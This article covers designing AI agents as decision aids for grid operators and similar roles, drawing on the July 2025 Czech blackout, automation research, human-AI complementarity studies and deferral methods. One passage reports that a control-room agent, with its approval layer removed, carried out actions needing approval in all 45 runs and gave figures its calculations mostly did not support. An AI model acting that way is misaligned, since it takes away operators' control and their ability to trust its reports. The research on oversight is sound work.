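# Designing AI agents as decision aids that fit their operators' cognition and goals

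## What a decision aid is and what operators need from it

A decision aid is a system that informs, recommends or prepares a decision for which a person remains responsible. That person, the operator, directs or supervises a process such as a power grid, a triage station or a data analysis. Older decision aids include alarm panels and programs that forecast electricity demand. Newer aids may be agents, which are AI systems that pursue a task over several steps and choose their own intermediate actions. Research on how people work with automatic equipment began in cockpits, chemical plants and power stations long before such agents existed, and much of it still applies.

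### The Czech grid on 4 July 2025

At 11:51 on 4 July 2025, a conductor broke on V411, a 400-kilovolt line in the Czech Republic that was carrying about 1,200 megawatts. Dispatchers at ČEPS, the national transmission grid operator, had a little over eight minutes before a large part of the network lost power. The fullest account of those minutes is *Grid Incident in Czech Republic on 4 July 2025* (2025), which an expert panel wrote for ENTSO-E, the association of European grid companies.

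ČEPS had planned for this failure. Grid companies follow the N-1 criterion, which requires the network to survive the loss of any single element. Twenty-five seconds before V411 failed, the control system calculated that losing it would load a smaller line, V208, to 98.2% of its limit, which is tight but acceptable. At 11:52 the load on V208 was 126.1% of its limit, and it later reached 142.9%.

The overload was easy to notice, although the current had already passed the 900 amperes that the equipment at the ends of the line could measure, so later figures are estimates. Understanding it was harder. The gap between 98% and 126% meant that something besides V411 had been lost. Between 340 and 440 megawatts of generation had been lost within a minute, and the dispatchers could not tell from which plants. Some were small plants on local networks that send ČEPS no live data. The largest single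 loss was at unit 6 of the Ledvice power station, where the boiler had shut down while the generator's circuit breaker stayed closed. A dispatcher learned this by telephone at 11:58:25, more than six and a half minutes after the boiler failed.

Meanwhile the dispatchers weighed their options. They can reroute power quickly by switching lines, or more slowly by ordering power stations to change their output. As the loads kept climbing, they looked for a switching solution and found none that worked. They tried changes in generation in the control system's simulator and judged them too slow. ČEPS also has a program that proposes remedies automatically, but it runs only every fifteen minutes. Its 11:50 run had detected no problem, and the next was due at 12:05.

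At 11:59:44 a dispatcher switched V208 off to prevent permanent damage to it. Three seconds later a protective relay opened one of the two remaining connections into the area, and the other tripped within a tenth of a second. The isolated area was about 1,800 megawatts short of power and collapsed almost at once. *Czech Republic without power* (2025), an analysis by the Warsaw research centre OSW, reports that about one million consumption points lost power, roughly a sixth of the country's total.

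The evidence doesn't show that a faster adviser would have saved the grid. ENTSO-E's *4 July 2025 grid incident in the Czech Republic* (2026), which summarises the panel's final conclusions, traces the overloads to the unexpected drop in generation after the line failed. If no effective switching action existed, no adviser could have found one. A good aid could plausibly have shortened the search for the missing generation, and it could have calculated remedies for the grid as it stood at 11:52 instead of 11:50, but it is unclear whether that would have been enough.

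Operators normally work under deadlines like this. On the night of the 2003 Italian blackout, an overloaded Swiss line could safely carry its load for only about fifteen minutes, according to ENTSO-E's predecessor, UCTE (2004).

### Advising, acting with approval and acting alone

An aid that advises leaves the action to the operator, while one that acts with approval prepares the action and carries it out once the operator agrees. The relay that opened the connection on 4 July, set to 2,880 amperes for three seconds, acted without needing anyone's confirmation. Engineers can predict what a relay will do because it follows a fixed rule, but predicting what an agent will do is much harder when it picks its own steps.

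In grid work, agents so far mostly handle analysis. *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers* (2026) describes agents that turn an engineer's request into calls to simulation software, run the simulations and summarise the results, with human oversight as a legal requirement under the EU's AI Act. Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos (2026), in *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin*, built an agent for the control room itself and tested it on a digital twin of the Greek transmission network, a computer model that takes in the grid's measurements. Their agent runs analyses without asking, up to a fixed number of steps, but needs the operator's approval to change the state of the system, send a notification or start an outside process. Each approval covers one use of one specific action. Because the level of autonomy depends on the action,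 asking how autonomous an agent is as a whole is usually too coarse.

The approval rule in that system sits in a software layer outside the language model. Across 1,416 benchmark runs with four different models, no action that needed approval went ahead without it. When Mylonas and colleagues removed that layer, the same model carried out the action in all 45 runs that called for approval. Its figures also became unreliable, and the underlying calculations supported them in only 39.2% of its answers.

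These tests show that the agent does not act without approval, but they don't measure how the operator decides whether to give it. A dispatcher with two minutes left may approve a proposal after barely reading it, and the agent is then close to acting alone, despite the approval.

### What the operator can and cannot do

Workload is the demand a task places on a person's limited attention and working memory. *Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators* (Marot, Rozier and colleagues, 2020) describes control rooms where people supervise dozens of screens, look for remedies largely by hand and rely on experience to know which ones are worth trying. According to the paper, newer operators concentrate so hard on understanding an unfamiliar situation that they may miss new information. Experts are quicker, but their typical weakness is overconfidence, which leads them to overlook unusual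 details that should have made them stop. Marot, Rozier and colleagues work at RTE, the French grid company, and know the job, but this part of their paper applies general psychology to dispatchers and reports no measurements of them.

A decision aid does not necessarily lower workload. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) cites a study in which performance got worse with computer aiding because the operators still made the decisions themselves, and checking the computer added to their work.

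Experienced operators also keep in mind more than a list of readings. They remember the predictions and decisions they have made and the actions they still have to take, which Bainbridge calls working storage. This takes time to build, so operators of manually controlled plants would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. If an agent hands over a problem with three minutes left, the operator has not had that time.

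Situation awareness is the broader term for perceiving what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. The Czech dispatchers perceived what was happening within about a minute, but their understanding stayed incomplete until the telephone call. It is hard to anticipate how an overload will develop without knowing what is causing it.

People are bad at sustained watching. Citing vigilance experiments published in 1950, Bainbridge says that even a highly motivated person can stay attentive for only about half an hour when very little happens on the display. Making people keep a log does not help much, since they can write down numbers without noticing what the numbers are.

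Judgement also shifts under time pressure, usually towards habit and away from calculation. In November 2006 the German company E.ON Netz switched off a high-voltage line, relying on experience instead of simulating whether the grid would still be secure. The grid was not secure, and when staff changed the connections at a substation to relieve another line, they made its overload worse and it became the first line to trip. Lecture slides from EPRG (2024), the energy policy group at Cambridge, give the investigators' interim explanation for the missing calculation as "due to the rush". More than 15 million households lost power, according to UCTE's *Final Report System Disturbance on 4 November 2006*. A simulation is the ordinary way to check such a move, so there is a fairly clear opening for an agent that can run one in seconds.

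An agent that helps with these limits also introduces automation bias, the tendency to follow a system's advice, or trust its silence, despite other available evidence. People may carry out a wrong recommendation or overlook a fault because no alarm sounded. The clean 11:50 result at ČEPS was one such silence, and anyone who still treated it as true at 11:52 would have been badly wrong. ENTSO-E gives no indication that anyone did, and the dispatchers began work on the fault immediately. Reliable systems probably make the bias worse, because checking them almost never reveals an error.

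### Bainbridge's argument

If people are this limited, the obvious response is to automate as much as possible. *Ironies of Automation* is about why that goes wrong.

A designer who sees the operator as the weak link automates every task they can and leaves the rest to the operator. The remaining tasks are an arbitrary set, and they tend to include handling the worst situations, because abnormal conditions are the hardest to specify in advance. In practice, the operator watches the automatic system and takes over when it fails.

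Taking over control requires skill, and skill fades without use. Experienced process operators bring a plant to a new level with a few smooth actions, while inexperienced ones overshoot and make it swing around the target. Bainbridge argues that after a long spell of monitoring, a formerly experienced operator may have become an inexperienced one. Knowledge of how the plant behaves also fades, because recall depends on how often people use it. An operator who has not been in control has no working storage to draw on. And something is already wrong with the process by the time an operator needs to step in, so taking over requires more skill than usual.

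Watching is in one respect worse, although it looks easier. Apart from the half-hour limit, the operator cannot check the computer's decisions as they happen, because the computer was given the task for deciding faster than a person and taking more variables into account. The operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable, and if human judgement was inadequate for the task in the first place, it is unclear how reliable that assessment is. Automation can also hide a fault by compensating for it. When one engine lost power on a China Airlines flight, the autopilot compensated by lowering the left wing, and the crew did not see how serious the problem was. When they disengaged the autopilot, the aircraft rolled and dived.

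A system that only gives advice avoids some of this, but not all of it, because the operator still decides. Bainbridge argues that people who follow advice react more slowly and less fluently than people who work out the actions themselves, and that they get no practice at thinking. Marot and colleagues include this concern in their definition of an assistant, which should make the operator's tasks more efficient "while still developing operator skills", a requirement that few software specifications include.

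Bainbridge proposed that operators control the process by hand for a short period each shift or practise on a simulator, and that automatic systems fail obviously. Where a person has to follow the computer's decisions in detail, she recommended that the computer reach them by methods and at a pace the person can follow, even if this is less efficient. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026) similarly argues that power system operators need the assumptions and computation behind an agent's recommendation as well as the recommendation itself.

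The 1983 paper is an argument supported by scattered studies, many of them from process plants and cockpit simulators, and contains no estimate of how quickly skills fade. Researchers would need to measure how much skill people lose when the aid is a modern AI system. The argument also does not explain every failure. The Czech dispatchers were short of data and time, and nothing in ENTSO-E's account suggests that they were out of practice.

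### Judging operator and agent together

Bainbridge concluded that it was no longer enough to divide tasks between people and machines by who does each one better, because this ignores how the two work together. Cognitive systems engineering, a field that Erik Hollnagel and David Woods founded in the early 1980s, similarly treats people and their technology as a single "joint cognitive system" and studies how well the whole system does the work. The field developed after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, when existing theories of safety could not explain how the operators had become so confused about what was happening.

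In this view, the system on 4 July included the dispatchers, the control software, the fifteen-minute program, the telephone line to the power company and the small plants that sent no data. Investigators found broken parts, including a loose coupling on the V411 conductor and a stuck valve at Ledvice. But the delay in learning that Ledvice had stopped producing arose from how the parts were connected, and testing each one separately would probably not have revealed it.

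Performance depends on the whole system, but responsibility stays with the person, as Marot and colleagues insist it should. Operators can therefore end up answering for mistakes that a badly matched aid made likely.

An agent can fit its operator's cognition, motivation and objectives. It fits their cognition when it gives help in an amount and form, and at a time, that a person with limited attention can use. It fits their motivation when they still have reason to think and stay in practice. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present on the night shift because the operators otherwise switched the process to manual. The automation may have worked well, but it left the operators with a dull job, and they wanted to regain their skill.

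Operators need to know which objective an agent is pursuing before they take its advice, which is easy to overlook when everyone seems to want the same thing. The dispatcher who switched off V208 wanted to prevent permanent damage to the line. An agent instructed to keep as many customers supplied as possible, for as long as possible, which is also a defensible aim, might have recommended leaving it on.

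To judge whether any of this makes an agent useful, we need to measure how well the operator does alone, how well the agent does alone, and how well they do together. Suppose an operator gets 70% of decisions right, an agent gets 80%, and the two together get 76%. A study that compared only the operator's results with and without the agent would report a success. Yet the pair does worse than the agent alone, so the operator is rejecting good advice more often than catching bad advice. Complementarity means that the pair does better than either member alone. A grid company may never let an agent switch lines alone, but it still needs to know how the agent would have done to tell whether its dispatchers' overrides are removing errors or adding them.

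## How advice and human judgement combine

An accurate decision aid can fail to improve decisions because the operator may reject its good advice or follow its bad advice. The operator may also treat the aid's agreement as confirmation when that agreement rests on evidence the operator already had. This error is harder to notice because the advice may be sound.

### What happens on average

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that appeared between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured how well people did alone, how well the AI did alone and how well the two did together. On average, people working with an AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people working alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39) than whichever of the two did better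 alone.

The average combines very different results for two types of task. In decision tasks, where people choose from a fixed set of options, teams scored 0.27 below their better member. In creation tasks, such as writing text or making images, they scored 0.19 above, though that figure comes from only 34 results and its confidence interval includes zero. Operators mostly make decisions, so the decision-task result is more relevant to them.

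Whether the person or the AI was stronger made an even bigger difference. The teams beat both by 0.46 where people outperformed the AI, but fell 0.54 below the AI where it outperformed people. Vaccaro and colleagues point to a set of experiments that changed only the task, keeping the same interface, participant pool and AI accuracy of 73%. People looking for fake hotel reviews got 55% right alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to follow it every time. People classifying birds got 81% right alone and 90% with the AI.

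One proposed explanation is that people who are good at a task also know when to overrule the AI. There is also a simpler reason. If the person is better at the task than the AI, the advice only has to add something to their judgement, whereas a person who is worse than the AI has to follow it nearly always and depart from it only when it is wrong, which is much harder.

Newer systems do not seem to have closed the gap between human-AI teams and the better member working alone, although the 2024 analysis found no overall effect in either direction among studies from 2022 and 2023, as *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes. The follow-up, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), used AI agents to find and read experiments on generative AI, and collected 1,955 results from 420 papers. Teams beat people alone by 0.53. Only 171 results came from experiments that also tested the AI alone,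 and in those the teams fell short of the better member by 0.35, or by 0.20 without the outlying experiments. The size of the loss is uncertain because the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage of the agents' work, and because peer-reviewed studies lag behind the newest systems. But the same pattern has now appeared in two almost entirely separate sets of studies.

Despite the shortfall, human and AI judgements often each contain useful information that the other lacks, but much of it is lost when a person combines them. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) points out that gains over either alone are well documented when a statistical method combines independent human and AI judgements.

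### Where teams lose accuracy

When operator and aid agree, the answer is usually settled, so a team gains or loses accuracy mainly where they disagree. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) gives exact conditions for a team that always keeps an answer both members gave. Such a team is more accurate than either member alone if, and only if, it is right more than half the time when it sides with the person against the AI, and also when it sides with the AI against the person. If the AI is the more accurate member overall, only the cases where the team sides with the person need checking.

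The conditions were applied to seven sets of clinical data, in which clinicians made a diagnosis, saw the AI's answer and then made a final decision. Three of the seven showed complementarity. In one of the other four, 12 radiologists read knee scans. Alone, the radiologists were right 76% of the time and the AI was right 80% of the time. The radiologists' final decisions were right 77% of the time. When they disagreed with the AI and kept their own answer, they were right 202 times and wrong 238 times.

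Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it, but their own counts don't fit that description well. The radiologists kept their first answer in 440 of 507 disagreements, and clinicians in the other three failures kept theirs in about 70%. The clinicians often overruled the AI, but in the wrong cases. In all three successes, the clinicians were slightly more accurate than the AI before working with it, which is consistent with the 2024 meta-analysis. The largest gain was in a study of spinal X-rays, where orthopaedists alone were 79% accurate, the AI alone was 78% accurate, and the two together were 88% accurate.

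### A model of shared evidence

How much an aid can add depends on more than its accuracy. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) presents a model in which it also depends on whether the aid has information the operator lacks.

The model starts with a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely beforehand, such as whether a power station has stopped producing. The evidence consists of cues, separate pieces of information that each point towards yes or no with some random error. The operator and the AI each have some of the cues, and they may share a few.

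A member's capability, written τ, is the number of cues it has multiplied by how informative each cue is. If a member adds up its cues and gives the answer they favour, it is right with probability

accuracy alone = Φ(√(τ / 2))

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. A capability of 0 gives 50%, 1 gives 76% and 2 gives 84%.

Evidence overlap, written λ, is the share of the AI's cues that the operator already has. An agent reading the same control-room measurements as the Czech dispatchers on 4 July 2025 would have had high overlap with them. An agent with live data from the boiler at Ledvice would have had lower overlap, and might have helped more even if it was worse at everything else.

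Two more numbers describe the operator's behaviour. Awareness, α, is the fraction of the true overlap that the operator allows for. At 1 the operator corrects for it fully, and at 0 the operator treats the AI's evidence as entirely new, an error that economists call correlation neglect. Trust, β, is a multiplier on the AI's evidence, where 1 is full weight and anything lower is undertrust. Because β describes what the operator does with the advice, it is closer to reliance than to trust in the usual sense of an attitude.

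The operator adds the two bodies of evidence with weights w_H for their own and w_A for the AI's, and answers according to whether the total favours yes or no. The weights are

w_H = (τ_H − α λ τ_A) / (τ_H − α² λ² τ_A)

w_A = β × τ_H (1 − α λ) / (τ_H − α² λ² τ_A)

where τ_H is the operator's capability and τ_A the AI's. The team's accuracy is then Φ(r), with

r = (w_H τ_H + w_A τ_A) / √(2 (w_H² τ_H + w_A² τ_A + 2 w_H w_A λ τ_A))

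The numerator measures how strongly the combined evidence points to the right answer, and the denominator measures its random error. The last term under the root is the penalty for counting shared evidence twice.

When α and β are both 1, the operator combines the evidence as well as anyone could, and the team is never less accurate than either member. Any shortfall in this model therefore comes from how the operator weights the evidence.

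### A worked example

In one example, an operator with capability 1 is right about 76% of the time alone, and an AI with capability 0.5 is right about 69% of the time. The operator gives both signals their full weight of 1, with no allowance for overlap.

With no overlap, r is 1.5 / √3, or 0.87, and the team is right about 81% of the time, almost five points more than the operator alone, even though the AI is less accurate than the operator. With full overlap, r falls to 1.5 / √5, or 0.67, and the team is right about 75% of the time, which is worse than the operator alone. An operator who knew about the overlap would have given the AI no weight and stayed at 76%.

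The loss occurs even though the AI has contributed no false information. The AI's cues are half of the operator's own, so adding them makes that half count twice. Because all the cues are equally informative, the extra weight only gives more influence to any random errors in that half. *A new model helps AI and humans team up effectively* (Zewe, 2026) describes an everyday case, in which a radiologist takes a wrong diagnosis as verified because the AI agrees with it.

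The same formula shows what happens as the AI improves. The operator alone stays at 76.0% throughout.

| AI capability | AI alone | Team, no overlap | Team, half overlap | Team, full overlap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 58.8% | 77.1% | 76.1% | 75.2% |
| 0.33 | 65.8% | 79.3% | 76.7% | 74.8% |
| 0.5 | 69.1% | 80.7% | 77.3% | 74.9% |
| 1 | 76.0% | 84.1% | 79.3% | 76.0% |

With full overlap, raising the AI's capability from 0.1 to one third makes the AI seven percentage points more accurate but the team slightly less accurate. Above one third the team recovers, and at a capability of 1 the harm disappears, because the AI then has every cue the operator has and counting them all twice doesn't change the decision. The dip is under half a point here, so it is more useful as a warning than as a forecast. It would be larger if the operator overtrusted the AI. For example, an operator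 who gave the AI's evidence double weight would fall to about 73% accuracy at a capability of 0.25.

### Complementarity, impairment and automation

Kong and colleagues divide the possible pairings of operator and AI into regions according to who is most accurate. The team is most accurate in the complementarity region, the operator alone in the impairment region, and the AI alone in the automation region. The boundaries have exact formulas for an operator who ignores overlap.

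Impairment requires an overlap above 1 − β/2, which is one half at full weight. It also requires the AI's capability to be below

τ_aug = τ_H (β + 2λ − 2) / β

In the worked example, the AI therefore does harm when the operator already has more than three quarters of the AI's evidence.

Automation begins when the AI's capability rises above

τ_auto = τ_H (2β − 1 + √((2β − 1)² + 8βλ)) / (4βλ)

At half overlap and full weight, the threshold is 1.62 times the operator's capability, where the AI alone is right about 82% of the time. If there is any overlap, a sufficiently capable AI will beat the team, because an operator who ignores the overlap keeps distorting evidence they should have left unchanged. More overlap raises the first threshold and lowers the second, so the range in which the team is best narrows from both ends and shrinks to a single point at full overlap.

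A larger AI does not necessarily overlap less with what its operator knows. If the AI learns cues at random from a fixed pool, and the operator knows 60% of that pool, then on average the operator already knows 60% of the AI's cues, however many it learns. To reduce the overlap, designers need to give the AI a different source of evidence or train it to detect what operators tend to miss.

The formulas also show how undertrust can protect a team from double-counting evidence. If the AI in the worked example gets a quarter of its full weight, the team's performance with full overlap rises from 74.9% to 75.9%, almost back to the operator's own level, because counting the shared evidence twice does little damage when the second count has little weight. With no overlap, the same reduction in weight lowers the team's performance from 80.7% to 78.3%. Raising operators' trust could therefore make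 decisions worse in one control room and better in another, depending on where each agent gets its information.

### The ChatBench estimates

Kong and colleagues estimated these quantities from real behaviour using ChatBench, a public dataset from 2025. In it, 643 online workers answered multiple-choice questions in maths, physics and moral reasoning with help from either GPT-4o or the much smaller Llama-3.1-8b. The estimates use 2,199 answers from 315 of the workers, who first answered alone and reported their confidence. Their accuracy rose from 61% alone to 82% with the AI.

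The workers gave the AI's evidence only about a quarter of its rational weight (β = 0.285), yet they sided with GPT-4o in 70% of disagreements. On most questions, the AI's measured accuracy was so close to 0% or 100% that the evidence could outweigh a worker's confidence even at a quarter of its weight.

GPT-4o's recommendations were right 88.4% of the time and the team was right 85.1% of the time, which puts the pair in the automation region. Llama's recommendations were right 78.7% of the time and its team 79.5%, a difference too small to distinguish the two. In a simulation, a rule that followed GPT-4o in about 92% of disagreements raised the team's accuracy by 2.6 percentage points, but the same kind of rule lowered the Llama team's accuracy by 1.4 points. This is probably because the workers could read each answer and judge its reasoning, while the rule used only their stated confidence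 and the AI's average accuracy on the question.

These workers had little to gain from undertrust. Estimated overlap was 0.07 for GPT-4o and 0.13 for Llama, and even in maths, where it was highest, it was only about 0.20. Impairment at full weight requires an overlap above one half, so the data Kong and colleagues used to test the model included no cases of its most striking prediction.

Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, analysed ChatBench differently and found that people working with GPT-4o were more accurate than GPT-4o alone. They put AI-alone accuracy at 71% for GPT-4o and 39% for Llama, compared with 88% and 79% in Kong and colleagues' analysis. Kong and colleagues scored the recommendation the AI gave in a worker's conversation and left out conversations without a definite one, so their baseline is probably too high as an estimate of the AI's accuracy with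 no worker involved. Whether the same deployment counts as automation or complementarity depends on what "alone" means, and anyone quoting such a result should say which meaning it uses.

Conversation may also add something that the formula leaves out. Riedl and Weidmann found that people improved even on questions the AI could not solve by itself. In a second dataset they analysed, 1,621 people received advice and explanations but could not reply, and they did worse than unaided people on every question the AI got wrong. A weighted sum of two fixed signals describes that kind of advice fairly well, but it is less suited to describing an operator who can question an agent and ask it to check its answer.

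### How far the model can be trusted

The mathematics works only if both members' evidence follows a bell curve. This assumption is reasonable when many small cues add up, but less so when one fact settles the matter, as the telephone call about Ledvice did. Someone who has such a fact should ignore the weighted average. The operator in the model cannot do this, because they apply the same weights to every case.

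The choices are also binary, with even odds beforehand, whereas faults and diseases are usually rare and operators usually have more than two options. Uneven odds are a minor problem, because Kong and colleagues prove that, for operators who ignore overlap, a member who alone matches or beats the team at even odds does so at any odds. Having more than two options is a bigger problem. ChatBench questions have four possible answers, so the researchers reduced each to right or wrong. The accuracy formula then differs from the AIs' observed accuracy by three or four points, so they used the observed accuracies instead.

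The estimate of awareness is the least certain. It was 0.32 with one method and 1, the highest possible value, with another. The two methods also gave different results for which AI overlapped more with the workers. Kong and colleagues reject the idea that workers ignored overlap completely, but the region formulas above assume they did, so the real boundaries are probably less strict. The estimate of trust varies less, from 0.22 to 0.37, depending on how the researchers treat questions that the AI always got right or always got wrong.

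Both AIs date from 2024, and much more capable ones have since replaced them. If the model is right, greater capability pushes more pairings towards automation and makes undertrust more harmful. But the workers were answering exam questions online, without having to run a process or answer for the consequences, and the researchers warn against applying the numbers to medicine or hiring. The idea of overlap seems more likely to apply in other settings than any of the estimates.

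### Whether complementarity is the right target

Complementarity is worth aiming for because, if a team is no more accurate than its better member, an organisation judging on accuracy alone could use that member and save the effort of combining the two.

*Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, Facchini and Durán, 2026) argues that complementarity is the wrong thing to aim at by itself. It draws on reliabilism, a theory of knowledge, to argue that a patient, for example, is justified in accepting a diagnosis that a doctor made with an AI if the process behind it is reliable. Along with proper validation, training, monitoring and control of software updates, a history of complementarity is evidence that the process is reliable, but it doesn't make the process reliable.

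Complementarity compares a team's accuracy with that of its better member, so a less accurate team can meet the standard while a more accurate one fails. For example, an operator and an agent who are each right 55% of the time and reach 58% together show complementarity. An operator at 85% and an agent at 95% who reach 94% together do not, although most patients would choose the second team. If the agent were perfect, no team could show complementarity, because none could be more accurate than the agent alone. An overall gain can also hide losses for a particular group of patients.

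The measure ignores cost as well. Ferrario and colleagues propose subtracting it:

net gain = reduction in error − k × cost

The reduction is measured relative to the better member, the cost may be in minutes or money, and k is the smallest improvement per unit of cost that the institution considers worthwhile. If checking an agent's advice takes two minutes a case and prevents one error in every hundred cases, each prevented error takes 200 minutes of an operator's time. That may be worthwhile in a cancer clinic but impossible in a control room. The paper's example is a forensic laboratory where an examiner and a voice-recognition tool usually agree. Checking the tool's output more carefully would add a little accuracy, but every extra step would need documentation that stands up in court, and the backlog would grow.

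The argument is convincing against using complementarity as a pass mark, and especially against regulators requiring it. It is less helpful for the practical decision, because it doesn't settle how much weight each kind of evidence should carry and leaves each institution to choose k for itself. Where the law requires a person to decide, the aid is worth having if it improves on that person's unaided decisions at an acceptable cost, even if the agent alone would be more accurate.

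Past complementarity is also a poor guide to the operator's current case. It can only be calculated once the right answers are known, which may take years for rare grid failures. By then the agent will probably have had several updates, and the operator will have learned new habits in using it, so the result may no longer apply to how they work together.

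## Which tasks the agent takes and which the operator keeps

Having both the agent and the operator judge every case is slow, and the radiologists who read knee scans showed that people often overrule an AI when they shouldn't. Designers can instead divide the work by function, so that the agent analyses and the operator decides, or by case, so that each handles the cases it is better at.

### Four stages, each with its own level

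The best-known scale of automation comes from a 1978 report by Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank on remotely controlled undersea vehicles. Its ten levels range from the person doing everything to the computer acting without consulting anyone. Around the middle, the computer suggests an action and carries it out if the person approves. One level higher, it acts unless the person vetoes the action in time.

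*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, selecting a decision and acting on it. Each stage has its own level of automation, from fully manual to fully automatic, because a single number cannot describe a system that collects data automatically but leaves every decision to a person. To choose the levels, designers first ask how a given combination would affect the operator's workload, situation awareness and skill. They then ask how reliable the automation is and how serious the consequences of a wrong action would be.

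The scheme gives an uneven profile for the Czech grid on 4 July 2025.

| Stage | What happened at ČEPS | What an agent could have taken on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gathering information | Largely automatic, but some small plants sent no live data and news of Ledvice came by telephone | Asking plant owners for the missing readings |
| Analysing it | The control system had calculated the effect of losing V411; dispatchers had to work out what else had failed | Comparing expected with actual loads to narrow down the missing generation |
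| Selecting a decision | Dispatchers searched for a remedy; a program proposed remedies every fifteen minutes | Testing remedies on the grid as it stood that minute |
| Acting | A dispatcher switched off V208; relays opened the remaining connections by themselves | Carrying out a switching sequence after approval |

The dispatchers lost the most time at the first two stages. An agent that only recommended switching actions would have worked on the third, where there may have been no good action to recommend. The table therefore supports giving the agent a lot of autonomy in gathering and analysing information and much less in choosing what to do. Some experimental evidence also supports this division.

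### What more automation costs when it fails

In 2014 Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and two colleagues pooled 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. They counted a system as more automated if it worked at a higher level or took over a later stage. Few of the experiments reported effect sizes, so the researchers ranked the conditions within each experiment and calculated rank correlations. A correlation of +1 means that a measure always rose with more automation, and −1 that it always fell.

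Routine performance improved with more automation (+0.51, from 16 experiments). When the automation broke down and people had to do the task by hand, those who had been using more automation did worse (−0.34, from nine experiments). Situation awareness also fell with more automation (−0.29), and so did reported workload (−0.24), but results for both varied a lot between experiments. Of the 12 experiments that measured reported workload, six found that it fell with more automation, two found that it rose, and four found no relation.

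Researchers call this trade-off the lumberjack effect, because the higher the tree, the harder it falls. The trade-off was much stronger in the six experiments where automation moved from analysing information to selecting an action. In those experiments, the degree of automation had a correlation of +0.68 with routine performance and −0.90 with performance after a breakdown. The proposed explanation is that people lose track of the situation when they no longer choose the actions themselves.

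The −0.90 correlation is less certain than it looks. Only two of the six experiments appear to have tested a complete breakdown, with correlations of −0.82 and −1. Rank correlations also show the direction of an effect but not its size, so a grid company cannot use them to estimate how many minutes its dispatchers would lose. The participants were students in 14 of the 18 experiments.

In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested the predicted trade-offs with licensed crews, who carried out realistic procedures in a full-scale nuclear power plant simulator with different degrees of automation. Situation awareness rose with more automation, the opposite of the prediction, and the expected effects on workload and on performance after a failure did not appear.

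Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defended the lumberjack effect in the same journal. Their reply, *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, points out that a plant valve failed in the simulator while the automated procedure system kept working. A working aid may well help people manage a broken valve, but the lumberjack effect concerns what happens when the aid itself fails. They also object that the study did not measure routine performance, and that its measure of situation awareness captured whether crews knew which readings mattered rather than what the readings were. The crews' own ratings of how far automation had left them out of the loop did follow the predicted pattern.

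The objection about the valve seems decisive for breakdowns. But it doesn't show that the original claim holds in control rooms, and Wickens and colleagues concede that it is still an open question whether the effect holds in complex real work. The nuclear study also describes a common situation, since operators face a fault in the process with a working aid more often than a fault in the aid, and its results for that situation are encouraging.

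A more recent experiment found part of the effect. Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, had 204 students direct simulated air traffic. For half of them, the automation highlighted pairs of aircraft on converging paths at the same altitude, and the student decided whether to intervene. For the other half, it resolved conflicts itself by sending one aircraft 1,000 feet higher. Both versions missed the same six of 30 conflicts. Students with the more automated version took 12.1 seconds longer to resolve the missed conflicts they caught, but the two groups did not differ reliably in how many they caught, and the difference in workload was not significant. A 12-second delay matters between two aircraft but would have mattered much less to dispatchers with eight minutes, though nobody has shown that the delay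 would be the same in a control room.

Some evidence from realistic tasks favors high automation. In Balfe and colleagues' *Impact of Automation*, workload in a complex control task fell as the level of automation rose, even during disruptions, and performance varied least between people at the highest level. A middle level gave much of the benefit, possibly at lower cost.

Leaving the choice of action to the operator is a reasonable default for a grid agent, but not a firm rule. It makes the most sense where operators would have to take over at short notice if the agent failed.

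### Passing individual cases to the operator

Dividing work by stage treats every case alike, although an agent may be excellent with some and hopeless with others. Learning to defer is a family of machine learning methods that divide the work case by case. In the version by Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, the system learns two functions. A classifier predicts the answer, and a rejector decides whether to use that prediction or hand the case to a person. If all errors cost the same and the person's time is free, the best rule is

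pass the case to the operator if P(operator right) > P(agent right)

where both probabilities are for the particular case, given what the system can observe about it.

Suppose a control room receives 1,000 alarms, and someone has to decide whether each is a real fault or a bad sensor.

| Data available | Alarms | Agent right | Operator right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full | 600 | 95% | 85% |
| Partial | 300 | 80% | 85% |
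| Almost none | 100 | 55% | 90% |

The agent alone would get 86.5% of the alarms right and the operator alone 85.5%. Under the rule, the agent handles the alarms with full data and the operator handles the other 400, and together they get 91.5% right. Because only one of them judges each alarm, the operator cannot double-count shared evidence or wrongly overrule the agent, but they also lose any benefit of a second opinion.

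The agent should keep a task when it is more likely than the operator to be right, so its own confidence is not enough to decide. If the agent has a 55% chance of being right about an obscure alarm and the operator has a 50% chance, the agent should handle the alarm.

Operators can rarely take every case that the rule would give them. If this operator has time for only 100 alarms, they should be the ones with almost no data, where the operator adds 35 percentage points per alarm, and not the ones with partial data, where the gain is five. The two then get 90.0% right. The next 300 alarms would add only another 1.5 points between them. With limited time, the rule becomes

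pass the case to the operator if P(operator right) − P(agent right) > c

where c is a threshold that rises until the number of cases fits the time available. In a live control room it also has to leave some slack, because a more important alarm may arrive in five minutes.

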